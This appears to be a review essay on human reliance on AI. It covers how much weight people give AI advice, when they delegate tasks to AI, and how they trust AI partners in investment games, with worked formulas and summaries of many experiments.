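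When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation short of a perfect one. Yaniv (2006) notes in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* that the gains from combining opinions shrink as the opinions become more correlated or more biased. If only the AI is biased, the best weight on its advice is lower. For example, if its estimates in the first example were also 10 too high on average and the person couldn't correct for it, the best weight would fall from 0.8 to 400 ÷ (400 + 100 + 10²), or 0.67.

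### Pathologists' estimates two weeks apart

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. In a regression of the second estimates, the weight was 0.55 on the experts' first estimates and 0.44 on the AI's predictions. The weight on the AI's predictions was 0.48 with a ten-second countdown for each image and 0.41 without a countdown.

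The paper interprets the positive weight as evidence of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. But the best-weight formula also gives a positive weight whenever an AI's predictions contain useful information, as they evidently did here. Without time pressure, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the AI, and with time pressure it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. To call 0.44 a bias, one would have to show that it was higher than the best weight.

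The two-week gap also makes the weight hard to interpret. Even if the experts had ignored the AI and simply estimated each image again, its predictions would have helped to predict their second estimates in a regression. This is because their first estimates were imperfect, so the AI's predictions contained extra information about the true percentages. This effect could account for part of the 0.44, and a comparison group that estimated twice without the AI would show how much. It could also explain part of the difference under time pressure, since hurried first estimates were less accurate. The usual procedure largely avoids the problem because people see the advice moments after their initial estimate.

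The experts' estimates became more accurate on average with the AI, but the same data look less favourable to it when scored as yes-or-no decisions. Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 had moved from the correct side to the wrong one in line with the AI's prediction, and 29 had moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

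### Do people give AI advice more weight than human advice?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same numerical advice and varied whether it appeared to come from an algorithm or from other people. Participants followed it more when they thought it came from an algorithm, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.45 for the algorithm's advice, compared with about 0.3 in typical studies of human advice. The result is evidence against the view that people generally resist algorithms, but it dates from before most people had used an AI chatbot.

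Rebholz and colleagues replicated the finding in a later reanalysis using their regression method. In another reanalysis, Himmelstein and Budescu found that it came from the first step of their model. People were more likely to adopt the advice outright if they thought it came from an algorithm, but those who compromised did not give it noticeably more weight. Experts as well as laypeople were more likely to adopt the algorithm's advice outright, although *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites Logg and colleagues for the view that experts are often more averse to algorithms.

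Such a preference may reflect beliefs about accuracy. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that only information suggesting how good the advice was had a unique effect on its weight. The labels "algorithm" and "human expert" are both information of that kind. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 20 percentage points higher gave its advice about 0.07 more weight, and those who were 20 points more confident in their own estimates gave it about 0.06 less. These are correlations, but they suggest that experiments comparing AI with human advice should also ask participants how accurate they believe each advisor to be.

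*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) compared the sources more directly. Its 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After an initial forecast, they saw advice that appeared to come from the city's own AI system, an external AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written all the numbers in advance. Each participant completed two rounds with each source.

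| Source of advice | Average weight of advice | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| External AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The human expert ranks first when weight of advice is averaged, but the city's AI system ranks first when it is estimated by regression. Regression gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the initial forecast, and participants evidently moved further towards the city's AI in those rounds. Changing how the averages treated extreme values and small distances made almost no difference, so the choice between averaging and regression mattered much more here than the cut-off.

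Neither column shows that people prefer one source. None of the differences between the averages was significant, and the margins of error for the regression weights overlap widely (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert). Each source also came with different forecasting tasks, in the same order for everyone, so the tasks may have caused any difference.

In rounds with advice from both AI systems, the regression gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's AI, 0.28 to the external assistant and 0.35 to the participant's own forecast. Liu and Sinchaisri tested how much accuracy participants lost by giving weight to their own forecasts. In some later rounds, they set the city's AI to be wrong by exactly as much as the external assistant, but in the opposite direction. If the right answer was 500 and the assistant forecast 450, the city's AI would forecast 550. The midpoint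 of the two forecasts was therefore always correct in these rounds. Participants did not know this, and their forecasts were off by 24.9 on average.

A preference for AI advice may also show up in opinions but not in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with an AI chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

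All these weights describe advice that people have already seen. In another part of the experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the external assistant's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 did not obtain it in any of the ten rounds that required a code. People can therefore give substantial weight to an AI's forecasts that appear automatically, while the forecasts have little influence if seeing them takes effort.

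## Delegating a task before seeing the AI's answer

In a delegation experiment, a bank employee might let the AI decide on a batch of loan applications without reading its verdicts first.

delegation rate = tasks handed to the AI ÷ all tasks the person could have handed over

People who delegate a task before seeing the AI's answer can't check it for mistakes when deciding, so they have to go by what they believe about the AI's accuracy and their own. They may also delegate to save themselves work, even if they expect the AI to do the task slightly worse.

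The delegation rate is calculated over all tasks, while the switch rate is calculated only over disagreements. Suppose the person in the 100-trial example delegated 65 trials at random. In about 39 of them, they would have given the same answer as the AI, so about 26 answers would change. They could expect 73 right answers (0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 60), the same number as if they had switched in a random 65% of disagreements. If people choose which trials to delegate, equal delegation and switch rates can lead to different numbers of right answers.

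### One choice for all later tasks

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing a statistical model make mistakes puts people off using it. In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three groups first did 15 practice cases, with feedback on the model's forecasts, their own, or both, respectively. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for all the next ten students. Each forecast within five points of the truth earned $1.

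Participants would have earned $1.78 on average from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. Even so, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than those who hadn't. This also happened in two online studies (410 and 1,036 participants) where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

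Across all five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues report that even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts. The difference was significant in three of the four studies that tested it, but not in the smaller online study (p = 0.11).

Losing some confidence in the model may have been reasonable, but people were mistaken to choose forecasts that were less accurate than the model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among those who had no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only its forecasts. The model was off by more than 20 points on average, which may have surprised people.

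How participants were paid also affected whether they chose the model. In a study with 206 participants, those who earned money for any forecast within 20 points of the truth chose the model less often than those whose pay depended on their average error. The easier target apparently made them more confident in their own forecasts.

A single choice reveals little about each participant. Someone who slightly prefers their own forecasts makes the same choice as someone who would never use the model. Participants could not use the model for only some of the students. Those who chose the model also had to make all ten forecasts themselves, so delegating saved them no work.

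People may be more willing to use an algorithm if they keep some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people chose an imperfect algorithm more often when they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market. Each of the 300 participants ran a firm that competed on price with one other firm, over five games of many rounds. At the start of each game, one group could hand all pricing for that game to an algorithm. A second group could have the algorithm recommend prices and override them in any round. A third group had no algorithm.

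On average, 53% of participants in the first group delegated their pricing to the algorithm, while 82% in the second group chose to receive its recommendations. Participants in the second group could ignore the recommendations and repeatedly overrode them, so the 29-percentage-point gap doesn't measure how much more people relied on the algorithm's prices.

Delegation in the first group fell by about five percentage points per game. The value of delegating depended partly on what the other firm did. Two algorithms facing each other would keep prices at the most profitable level, but only about a quarter of markets had two algorithms after the first game. The decline therefore needn't mean that participants came to doubt the algorithm's competence.

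### Switching and blind delegation in one experiment

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared people who could see the AI's prediction with people who had to delegate without seeing it. The 72 online participants predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. Next to each fact, they saw how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000.

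After 20 practice trials, participants completed 40 trials in which a right final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents. They always made their own prediction first. Half of them then saw the AI's prediction and, if it differed from theirs, chose which one to submit. The other half chose between the two in every trial without seeing the AI's prediction. Everyone then learned whether their own prediction and the AI's had been right.

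Zhang and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's confidence and whether the AI lacked one of the eight facts, marital status. Together, the three variations produced eight groups of nine people.

Participants used the AI's prediction about equally often whether or not they could see it (p = 0.64). This is weak evidence that seeing the prediction makes no difference, because there were only 36 people in each group. The comparison also mixes two measures, the switch rate for visible predictions and the delegation rate for hidden ones.

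This matters if people delegate mainly when they are unsure. They probably disagree with the AI more often in those cases, so they would delegate more often in hidden disagreements than overall. Zhang and colleagues had both predictions for every trial, so they could have calculated the delegation rate for hidden disagreements alone.

Showing the AI's confidence had a clearer effect. Participants who saw it used the AI's predictions more when its confidence was above 80%, whether or not they could see the predictions. Participants who didn't see the confidence used the AI about equally often at every confidence level.

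But final accuracy did not improve. The AI was right in 75% of trials and participants alone in 65%. The AI was also more accurate at every confidence level, so the best policy was to use its prediction every time. The confidence score would have been useless to the rational decision-maker discussed earlier, because it would never have changed their choice. The average bonus of $1.16 implies that participants were right in about 70% of the 40 trials, assuming practice trials paid nothing.

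Telling participants that the AI lacked information about marital status made no significant difference. Their response was sensible because the two versions of the AI were almost equally accurate.

A second experiment, with nine more people, found no sign that explaining the AI's predictions changed how often people used them. Zhang and colleagues always showed people the prediction in this experiment, because the explanation showed how each fact had influenced the AI and would have revealed the prediction anyway. Researchers studying blind delegation can tell people how reliable the AI is, but they can't easily explain a particular answer without revealing it.

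### Experience with other tasks

People who see an AI system fail at one task may stop using it for another. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 611 online participants, who forecast how much water two invented crops would need. The forecast was easier for one crop because participants received a hint about which weather data to use.

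Participants first saw 20 examples of the AI's forecasts for each crop and made ten practice forecasts of their own with feedback. In each of ten further rounds, they made their own forecasts and then, without seeing the AI's, decided for each crop whether to use the AI's forecast instead. A perfect forecast earned 35 coins, and each unit of error cost one coin. One of these forecasts, picked at random, determined their bonus.

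For some participants, the AI made the best possible forecasts for both crops. For others, it did so for one crop but made large systematic errors on the other. The experiment also varied the unpredictable part of the crops' water needs, which was either small but constant or large but rare. The table shows how often participants delegated a crop for which the AI made the best possible forecasts.

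| Crop | Unpredictable variation | AI equally good on the other crop | AI makes systematic errors on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easier | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Harder | Small, constant | 78% | 73% |
| Harder | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

All the differences were significant except the one in the third row. Almost every participant would have done best by delegating every time. In the group with small variation and an AI that was good on both crops, participants' own forecasts for the easier crop were off by 7.8 units on average, and the AI's were off by 2.5. Delegating was therefore worth about 5 coins (38 pence), yet participants delegated less than half the time.

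Erlei and colleagues argue that the AI's errors on one crop should not affect delegation of the other. Participants had seen only 30 of the AI's forecasts for each crop, so errors on one might reasonably have made them doubt its forecasts for the other. Such doubt can't explain the last row, where errors on the easier crop made people delegate the harder one more often. It doesn't fit the second row well either, because those participants delegated the easier crop less although their estimates of the AI's accuracy on it did not change significantly.

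Participants also responded to errors on the crop they were delegating. When the AI made systematic errors on the easier crop, people who forecast better than the AI delegated 10–20% of the time, while those who forecast worse delegated about 55% of the time. For the harder crop, people delegated less when the AI made errors, regardless of their own accuracy, possibly because they could not judge their own forecasts without the hint.

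#### Measuring the beliefs directly

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people after every trial what they believed about the AI. The 240 participants each completed three tasks in random order, with ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

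In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. They also rated their confidence in their own ability.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 percentage points higher a participant put the AI's chance of being right at the end of one task, their starting belief on the next was about 3 points higher (4 points in a simpler analysis). Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone who knows little about an AI can reasonably take its performance on one task as weak evidence about another.

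People's experience with the AI in one task seems to have influenced their beliefs at the start of the next. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task predicted these starting beliefs when the analysis left out the beliefs people had stated in that task. Because the order of tasks was random, this suggests that carry-over doesn't come only from some people being more optimistic about AI throughout.

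Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared changes in belief with Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far new evidence should move a belief. In their version, a starting belief counts as a certain number of earlier observations, *S*. After trial *t*, the belief should change as follows:

new belief = old belief + (outcome − old belief) ÷ (*S* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 60% and an *S* of 4. If the AI's first answer is right, the belief should rise to 0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 5, or 68%. If it is wrong, the belief should fall to 48%. Participants changed their beliefs by only 0.52 times as much as the rule prescribed, so this person would end up at about 64% after a right answer or 54% after a wrong one.

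The researchers found *S* by asking participants before each task what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. The result therefore compares how much people changed their minds with how much they predicted they would. Participants may have updated too little, or overestimated how much one answer would affect them. Fewer than half of the trials passed the strictest quality check on these predictions, although looser checks gave similar results (0.47 to 0.49).

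People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. The odds of delegating rose by about 21% for every 10 points of belief in the AI and fell by about 14% for every 10 points of self-confidence. Biswas and colleagues say beliefs about the AI had the stronger influence, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that.

Their test of rational delegation is also easy to pass, because it only requires people to delegate more as their belief in the AI rises. A stricter test would check whether people delegated when they thought the AI was more likely to be right than they were. The researchers could have run this test, since they collected both ratings.

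### Letting an AI answer and using its advice

People may want an AI's advice but not want it to act alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of reliance in quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. The players made 387 decisions about whether to delegate to an AI and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer they could see.

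In "tossup" questions, a moderator read out clues that became easier, and the first player to buzz could answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one could lose the team 5 points and bar all its members from answering that question again. The AIs could buzz and answer on their own unless their team muted them for the rest of the game, so leaving an AI unmuted was a form of delegation.

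The "bonus" questions used an ordinary sequential design, in which the human players first agreed on their own answer, saw the answers of their two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer.

In one tossup, an AI buzzed with "Willy Wonka" after a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it. Muted AIs still gave suggestions on bonus questions. An AI can be able to answer many questions and still buzz too early, so muting it doesn't necessarily mean the team has no use for its answers.

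Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Gor and colleagues estimate that teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every AI would perform. 9% of muting decisions came at the ideal moment, 73% came too late and 18% came too early. Players couldn't have known the ideal moment, so the timing figures are a poor measure of their judgement.

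The paper also states that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which doesn't fit its other figures. If 18% of decisions were early by an average of 9.8 questions and the rest were on time or late, the overall average could be at most 1.8 questions early.

On bonus questions, the teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%. Choosing a right AI answer whenever there was one would have given 77.6%, so the human players must have got some questions right that both AIs got wrong.

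The tournament doesn't show whether people are more willing to adopt an answer than to delegate, because the two kinds of question also differed in scoring and time pressure, and on tossups the AI took part unless the team muted it. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones. Muting would presumably help less often with AIs that made fewer mistakes.

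### Handing over parts of a larger task

AI agents can carry out multi-step tasks, so people can delegate some steps and do the rest themselves. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people could delegate jobs such as editing text or choosing images to an AI teammate. The paper examines whether delegation is associated with better work, and notes that any benefit may come from matching tasks to the AI's strengths. Because people chose what to delegate, an association wouldn't show that delegating more would improve the rest of their work.

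An agent may also take actions that nobody can undo. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave students five tasks to hand to an agent, including finding a payment deadline in a folder and sending an email to a professor. The tasks differed in how much private information they exposed, how serious a mistake would be and whether the student could undo it. A student might delegate the search but not the email, even if they thought the agent equally good at both. It is hard to tell which of these features matters most, because there were only five tasks and they also differed in content.

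The AI can also decide which tasks go to a person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a system split questions into subtasks, answered those on which its confidence was at least 0.8, and passed the rest to a person. People received 48.6% of the subtasks on one set of factual questions, but only 0.5% on a set called QuALITY. Because these percentages depend on the AI's confidence, they don't measure people's willingness to delegate. To measure reliance in such a system, researchers would have to track how often people review or override the AI's answers.

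*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which people considered 45 uses of AI agents in everyday life and work. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. An experiment that offers only "do it yourself" or "let the AI do it" leaves out this option. However, what people say they would delegate in a survey may differ from what they actually delegate.

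### How much should people delegate?

If only accuracy matters, people should delegate each case in which the AI is more likely to be right than they are. If delegating also saves work, they should do so whenever:

value of effort saved > value of a right answer × (own accuracy − AI's accuracy)

Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, and a person is right 90% of the time while the AI is right 80% of the time. The person earns 5 cents more per task on average by doing it themselves than by delegating it. If they would give up more than 5 cents to avoid the work, they should delegate, even though the AI is less accurate.

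The best delegation rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a bank employee has 100 loan applications to assess.

| Applications | Number | Employee right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 95% | 90% |
| Difficult | 40 | 50% | 70% |

If effort doesn't matter, the employee should delegate only the 40 difficult applications and can expect 57 + 28 = 85 right decisions. But if the employee values avoiding the work on one application as much as a tenth of a right decision, delegating the 60 routine applications as well loses three right decisions and saves work worth six. The best delegation rate then rises from 40% to 100%, which a researcher who looked only at accuracy would call overreliance, because expected accuracy falls from 85% to 82%.

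If all cases look alike, this reasoning implies delegating either all of them or none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches the same result in its basic model, then adds a cost for fitting AI into part of one's work. This cost grows faster the more a person delegates. If *f* is the gain per task before this cost, and the cost of delegating a share *d* of the work is δ*d*², the total is *fd* − δ*d*². It is highest at:

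best share to delegate = *f* ÷ 2δ

The share ranges from 0 to 1. If *f* is 4 cents and δ is 5 cents, the best share is 40%. With the same δ, the person should delegate everything if *f* is 10 cents or more.

Delegation can also reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models a student who can have AI write an essay. Delegating saves the student time and effort, but they learn less than they would by writing it themselves. If the time and effort saved are valuable enough, the student will delegate even when the AI's essay is worse than their own would have been.

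The amount of delegation that is best for the person delegating may be too much for someone else. If the bank employee delegates all 100 applications, the employee saves the work, but the bank ends up with three more wrong decisions. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* describes the same conflict between a worker's private gain and an institution's interest in quality. Researchers therefore have to specify whose gains and losses they are counting before they say that someone delegates too much.

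In most of the experiments above, delegating saved participants no work. Dietvorst, Zhang, Erlei and their colleagues had participants make their own predictions even if they delegated, and Normann and colleagues made them click through every round. This makes it easier to attribute the choice to beliefs about accuracy, but these experiments probably understate how much people delegate when it saves them work. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, delegating saved work, so participants who chose the AI may have thought it more accurate or wanted to finish sooner.

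Researchers can also remove differences in accuracy to look for other motives for delegating. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants solved puzzles that determined another person's pay, and could then let another set of solutions count instead of their own. These solutions came from another person in the session for some participants, and for others from an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to fail as often as the people in the room. A difference in average ability therefore can't explain why people delegate more or less often to the machine than to a person. The researchers were interested in another possible reason, which is that people may want something else to take the blame for a bad result.

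## Investment games in which the AI decides what to return

In an investment game, one player hands over money and another decides how much to return. Economists usually call it the trust game. In the version that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995, two anonymous players each start with $10. The first player sends any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player returns as much as they like and keeps the rest.

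If both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other, the second player will return nothing, so the first will send nothing. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes an experiment in which 30 of the 32 first players nevertheless sent something, and the average was $5.16. They got back about 50 cents less than they had sent, or roughly 30% of the tripled money. A second group read a summary of the first group's results before playing. Its first players sent $5.36 on average and got back $6.46, or 40% of the tripled money.

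### When sending pays

In experiments with AI, the second player is a chatbot or a simpler program. For example, a person might start with 100 points, send *x* of them, and get back a share *r* of the tripled amount.

final points = 100 − *x* + 3*rx* = 100 + (3*r* − 1)*x*

Sending adds to the person's points if *r* is more than one third and reduces them if it is less.

| Share returned (*r*) | Final points after sending 50 | Final points after sending 100 |
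|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 87.5 | 75 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 110 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 150 |

Each point sent changes the expected final points by the same amount, so someone who only wants to maximise that total should send all 100 if they expect *r* to average more than one third, and nothing if they expect it to average less.

This assumes that the share returned doesn't depend on the amount sent, but in the first group of the 1995 experiment it apparently did. On average, the six people who sent $5 got back $7.17 and finished with $12.17, while the five who sent all $10 finished with $10.20.

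Most people send only part of their money. In that group, 25 people did so, while five sent everything and two sent nothing. Human second players also tend to return a share close to the threshold. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites an average of 0.372 from a meta-analysis of games between people. When the expected share is that close to the threshold, a small change in it should move someone who cares only about expected points from sending nothing to sending everything.

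### Humanlike chatbots in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues used the game to test whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems human. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant chatted with one of four versions of a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally at varying speed, and was warm and empathetic. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and wrote in a neutral, factual tone.

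Participants then played one round of the game with the AI, starting with 100 points that they could convert into a bonus. On a five-point scale, they rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the least humanlike one, and they sent it more messages. But they did not entrust more points to it: the standardised difference was 0.002, and a further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

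Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that humanlike design did not produce over-trust in these everyday conversations. That conclusion is less secure because participants were told that the AI's decision process was unknown and that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed the second statement should have expected to get nothing back from any version, so the instructions could have hidden an effect of the design. However, participants' ratings of their trust didn't rise overall either, which suggests that the instructions are not the whole explanation.

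The researchers suggest that trust stayed the same because the humanlike design did not make the chatbot seem more competent. That could explain the ratings, but competence matters little in the game, since an AI needs no skill to return points. The chatbot also gave no bad advice, so the experiment could not test whether humanlike design makes people accept it.

### Human and AI partners

An older experiment controlled what people could expect to get back. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, gave 229 participants $10 each and paired them with one of three kinds of partner. The first group played with a person. The second played with a "robot", a program that chose how much to return by picking at random from the amounts people had returned after receiving the same sum. The third played with the same program, but another participant kept whatever it did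 not return. The researchers explained these rules to everyone.

The three groups sent $6.01, $6.11 and $6.18 on average. Since the program copied human returns, participants had no reason to expect more or less from it than from a person. With 71 to 85 people per group, though, a true difference of about a dollar in either direction is still possible.

Participants who sent less felt guiltier when another person stood to gain from their money, but not when they played with the program alone.

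*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) did find that people sent money less often when an AI chose the return. In this version of the game, both players started with five units, and the first player could either keep everything or send two units, which became six. Participants made one decision for the case where the other person chose how much to return, and another for the case where an early version of ChatGPT chose on that person's behalf. In both cases, the other person kept whatever was not returned. Participants sent the two units 74% of the time when a person would decide and 62% when ChatGPT would.

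Dvorak and colleagues interpret this as an adverse reaction to AI, probably from a general lack of trust. But the caution was justified, because ChatGPT often returned little, and senders earned less when it took over the decision at random than when no AI was involved. People returned 2.55 units on average to a human sender, more than the two units the sender had spent. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't have learned this during the experiment. They may have guessed well or disliked dealing with an AI.

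Expectations may also explain the difference between the two experiments. Schniter and colleagues told people that the program would return what humans had returned, while participants in the later experiment had to guess what ChatGPT would do. The experiments also differed in their participants and in the kind of AI, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

#### When the AI sends first

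Some experiments reverse the roles so that the person decides what to return, which makes their results easy to misread. *In bot we trust?* (Upadhyaya and Galizzi, 2023) tested 539 people, who learned that a first player, either a person or a bot, had already trusted them. They could then split the proceeds, with 70 credits each, or take 100 and leave the other player with nothing. They chose to split in 58% of cases when the first player was a person and 42% when it was a bot.

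Despite its title, the experiment measures how people treat a bot that has trusted them. Participants risked nothing in their choice, so the 42% doesn't show how much they would trust a bot. Upadhyaya and Galizzi were replicating a study by Karpus and others (2021), who found that people trusted AI partners about as much as human ones but were more willing to exploit them.

### Learning from repeated rounds

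A single round shows what people expect before they have any experience of their partner. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) studied how people's behaviour changes as they gain that experience. In their experiment, 148 people played 20 rounds with each of six partners, presented as human or AI through pictures and labels. A program controlled all the partners and made them reciprocate with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%.

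Participants at first invested equally often in human partners and partners labelled AI, but over time they invested more often in those labelled AI. They were also less likely to stop investing in an AI than in a human after a loss. Investment in human partners fell faster when returns were rarer, but the probability of a return made no significant difference to how investment in AI partners changed over the rounds.

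To find out why, the researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model. Each outcome moves a person's expectation part of the way towards it, as in the belief-updating rule from the previous section, but here a learning rate sets how far. Suppose someone's expectation is 0.5 and a loss counts as 0. A loss lowers the expectation to 0.35 if the learning rate is 0.3, but only to 0.45 if it is 0.1. The model allowed different rates for good and bad outcomes. Participants had a lower learning rate for bad outcomes when the partner was an AI, but similar rates for good outcomes with both kinds of partner.

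Tan and colleagues describe trust in AI as more resilient, but the same result could equally mean that people fail to notice when a partner is unreliable. In a game that triples the money, a partner who returns something only 25% of the time gives back only 75% of the investment on average, even if each return is the full tripled amount, so someone who keeps investing loses money.

Part of the extra investment may not reflect trust. The model also estimated that people's choices followed their expectations less closely with AI partners. Choosing more randomly would raise investment in partners that people would otherwise mostly avoid.

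*Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* reports, by contrast, that people who played 50 rounds with reliable or unreliable partners adjusted their investments to the partner's behaviour, whether the partner was labelled human or AI. In Jayasekara and Prisse (2025), *Intrinsic Honesty and Trust in AI*, participants played with AI systems that had different "personalities". They trusted a socially oriented AI, which gave consistent and rewarding returns, more than a competitive or an exploratory one. Trust was hard to restore once an AI had broken it, however high it had been at first.

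### What the amount sent measures

If people cared only about expected points, the amount they sent would show whether they expected to get back more than a third. Livingston, Rankich and Shen (2024), in *Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?*, planned to vary those expectations in an experiment with 360 people, each playing three games with ChatGPT. They either told ChatGPT to play like a rational, self-interested person, told it to play like someone who believes in fairness and reciprocity, or gave it no guidance on how to decide. If participants know which instructions ChatGPT received, differences in the amounts they send show how much they respond to the return they expect.

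A language model has no use for the money, and a sentence in its instructions may determine how much it returns. Participants therefore have to guess how somebody set up the AI as well as how it behaves by default. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), language models returned between 23% and 32% in a single round, compared with 17% for humans. If the experimenter triples the money, the sender gets back less than they sent at all of these rates.

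Newer models may predict lower returns from other players. Yan and colleagues asked 20 language models to predict what share a second player would return. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the human data, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were lower on average. The predictions mainly concern other players, although GPT-4.1's also helped forecast what it would return itself.

#### Generosity and the recipient

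People may also send money because they want the other player to have it. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) cites an experiment by Cox (2004), in which people sent $6.00 on average in the trust game and $3.60 in an otherwise identical game where the second player could return nothing. By that comparison, only $2.40 of the $6.00 depended on the hope of a return. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, add that senders have lost money on average in many experiments, which would be hard to explain if they sent it purely as an investment.

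Evidence suggests that generosity isn't the main reason people send money. If it were, they should send more to a poor partner than to a rich one, but *Does the Trust Game Measure Trust?* (2012) found that they didn't.

People's generosity toward an AI partner depends on whether they think the money will go to another participant, back to the experimenter, or to nobody. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis reviewed more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* and found that researchers handled the machine's earnings, and explained them to participants, in very different ways. Upadhyaya and Galizzi, citing this review, report that 132 out of 160 studies gave participants no specific information about these earnings.

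In *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people who simply decided how much to give a machine gave almost twice as much when told that a human would receive its earnings as when told nothing about who would. Schniter and colleagues found no such effect in the trust game, perhaps because their participants could hope to get money back and thought less about who would keep the rest. Comparing the amounts sent in different studies is risky until researchers agree on what to tell participants.

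Participants in Jayasekara and Prisse's experiment trusted the AI less when it started with the same amount of money as they did. They may have thought it unfair for the AI to end up with more than they had, which is a different concern from whether it would return anything.

#### Attitude to risk

Two people can trust an AI equally, with identical beliefs about what it will return, and still send very different amounts because one of them dislikes risk more. Suppose an AI returns half of the tripled money with a probability of 75% and nothing otherwise. The average share returned is 0.375, which is more than the one third needed to break even, so someone who maximises expected points sends all 100 and ends up with 150 points or none. A more cautious person who values each doubling of their final points equally would do best by sending only 25, ending up with 112.5 points or 75.

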